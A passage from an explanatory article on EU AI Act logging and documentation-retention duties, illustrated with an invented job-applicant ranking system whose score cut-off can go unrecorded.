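The signed test reports are the closest thing to an approval record, but a signature on a report of tests run at 0.6 doesn't mean that the signer chose that value or considered any other.

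### What the system has to log

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system.

Article 12 doesn't specify any log fields for most systems, although VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, calls the record-keeping requirements strict. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, are the exception and must contain at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

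Whether a log must include the threshold in force is therefore debatable. Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and nobody can trace a rejection to its cause without knowing the threshold. But the duty concerns events, and a default that nobody changes doesn't produce one. A cautious provider would log the threshold with every decision, since doing so takes almost no extra work.

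*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even detailed system logs are not enough where people and AI work together. Typical logs contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures, according to the paper, come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a person who doesn't really exercise oversight. In hiring, for example, a log might show that a recruiter opened the ranking of applicants but not whether the recruiter could see those below the cut-off. This is a proposed reading of Article 12, and a regulator might accept less.

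### How long the records last

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires documentation to be kept for ten years, while *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
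| Documentation of quality management | Provider | The same 10 years |
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | 6 months |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | 6 months |

Both log periods must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so six months may be too short for some uses. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can require shorter periods. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law requires.

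The words "under their control" matter for agents because the model may run on another company's servers. That company may then have the only full record of what the model received, and that record may be outside the control of both the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system.

### An invented example: ranking job applicants

In this invented example, a vendor sells employers an agent system that ranks job applicants. A worker agent summarises each application, a judge model scores it from 0 to 1, and recruiters see only applicants who score 0.6 or above. The 0.6 cutoff is the default in an open-source grading library, and nobody at the vendor chose it.

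The vendor puts the system on the market on 1 February 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. On 10 March an employer with too many applicants for one job raises the cut-off to 0.65. The system then rejects a woman who scored 0.62.

| Fact | In the documentation? | In the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| The released cut-off was 0.6 | Probably, as a parameter or classification choice | Not expressly required |
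| The reason for 0.6 | Yes, if it is a key design choice | No |
| The library supplied 0.6 | Not expressly; the library and its version should appear | No |
| The applicant scored 0.62 and was rejected | No | Probably, as an event needed for monitoring |
| The employer raised the cut-off to 0.65 | No | Only if this counts as a relevant event |
| Who approved 0.65, and why | No | Not expressly required |

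The employer's change is the fact most likely to go unrecorded, because Annex IV covers relevant changes "made by the provider" and the employer is a deployer. If the vendor had planned for customers to choose any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, its documentation would describe that option but not each customer's choice. Article 12 might require a log entry if the change could amount to a substantial modification, but a change within a planned range is less likely to be one. The better argument for logging it is that the employer can't monitor the system properly without knowing its own cut-off.

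The library's developers don't have to explain their default either. Article 25 normally requires a supplier of tools or components to agree in writing with the provider on the information it will supply, and the Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. But tools that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The vendor can find 0.6 in the library's source code but may not find the reason for it there.

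If the vendor does find it, an honest entry in the documentation would be "library default, no rationale". Having to write that down before release might prompt someone to test the number, which may be the most useful effect of Annex IV. But the vendor could also make up a plausible reason afterwards, and the documentation wouldn't show that.

### Logs that expire before the documentation

The employer may delete the log of the rejection on 10 September 2028 if six months is long enough for this purpose. The vendor must keep its documentation until 1 February 2038. If the applicant complains in January 2029, an auditor can read how the vendor designed the system but has no record of her score or of the 0.65. Since the documentation gives a cut-off of 0.6, the auditor would probably assume, wrongly, that she scored below it.

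Four or five months of extra delay is not unusual for a complaint. Ojewale and colleagues describe two hypothetical investigations, one into a bank's mortgage chatbot and one into software that drafts doctors' notes. In both, people discover the problem only months after the system goes into use.

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office may order a company to retain the data and documents needed to check its compliance, which can stop logs from expiring. This power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. A vendor that builds on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. An order can't restore logs that the employer has already deleted.

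Documentation can also lose information. If the vendor raises the default to 0.7 in 2030 and edits the document to match, the old value may disappear. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, which should mention the old value, but Article 18 doesn't expressly require the vendor to keep every past version. Keeping a dated copy of each version would be safer.

The documentation can also disappear before the logs do, because the ten years start when the system goes on the market, not when customers stop using it. If an employer were still using the 2028 system in 2039, it would have to keep new logs for six months, but the documentation that explained them might already be gone.

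### Limits from data-protection law

The log of a rejection contains personal data, even if it holds only an applicant's number and a score. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose they are processing it for. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act generally does not affect the GDPR.

An employer who fills a job in two weeks may have little reason to keep the other applications. The AI Act requires it to keep the logs for at least six months, but doesn't say whether they must contain whole applications. Keeping only scores and cut-offs would protect applicants' privacy better and still reveal the 0.65 cut-off later, but it wouldn't let anyone rerun the ranking or check whether the judge had misread an application. An employer that keeps full applications for two years in case of a discrimination claim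 must be able to justify that period.

Like the refund shop, the employer can keep a dated history of its settings for longer than it keeps personal data. That history would show that the cut-off for this job was 0.65 on 10 March, although the rejected applicant's score would have been deleted.

Deleting data can also remove the evidence behind a threshold. The Omnibus allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose the vendor finds that a cut-off of 0.7 would exclude far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others, so it stays at 0.6. The vendor keeps its signed test report for ten years, but an auditor in 2030 probably couldn't repeat the calculation because the data would have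 been deleted.

A provider that processes sensitive data to test for bias also has to record why it needed that data. The Act is therefore more explicit about recording the reason for a bias test than the reason for the cut-off being tested.

### The missing logging standards

Technical standards could specify what a log must contain. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk rules by August 2025. They missed that deadline, and a Commission FAQ described the work as still in progress. The delay was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. The standards were still pending in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

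If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still in draft in 2025. Publication by ISO and IEC would not by itself give providers the presumption.

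Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. The common scaffold description that Gertler and colleagues propose could be a starting point, though following it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Colorado's law

Gertler and colleagues report that Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI law, requires developers to provide documentation for automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions". The applicant-ranking system would probably qualify, since it hides some applicants from the recruiter. Like the EU's rules, the Colorado duty depends on what the system helps to decide, so it wouldn't cover most coding agents or the refund shop.

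Gertler and colleagues found that neither law provides for a common record of an agent's scaffold, and nor do the South Korean and Californian AI laws they examined. A vendor that sells the same ranking system in Europe and Colorado may therefore have to describe it twice, and neither description has to include the cut-off that an employer set for one job.
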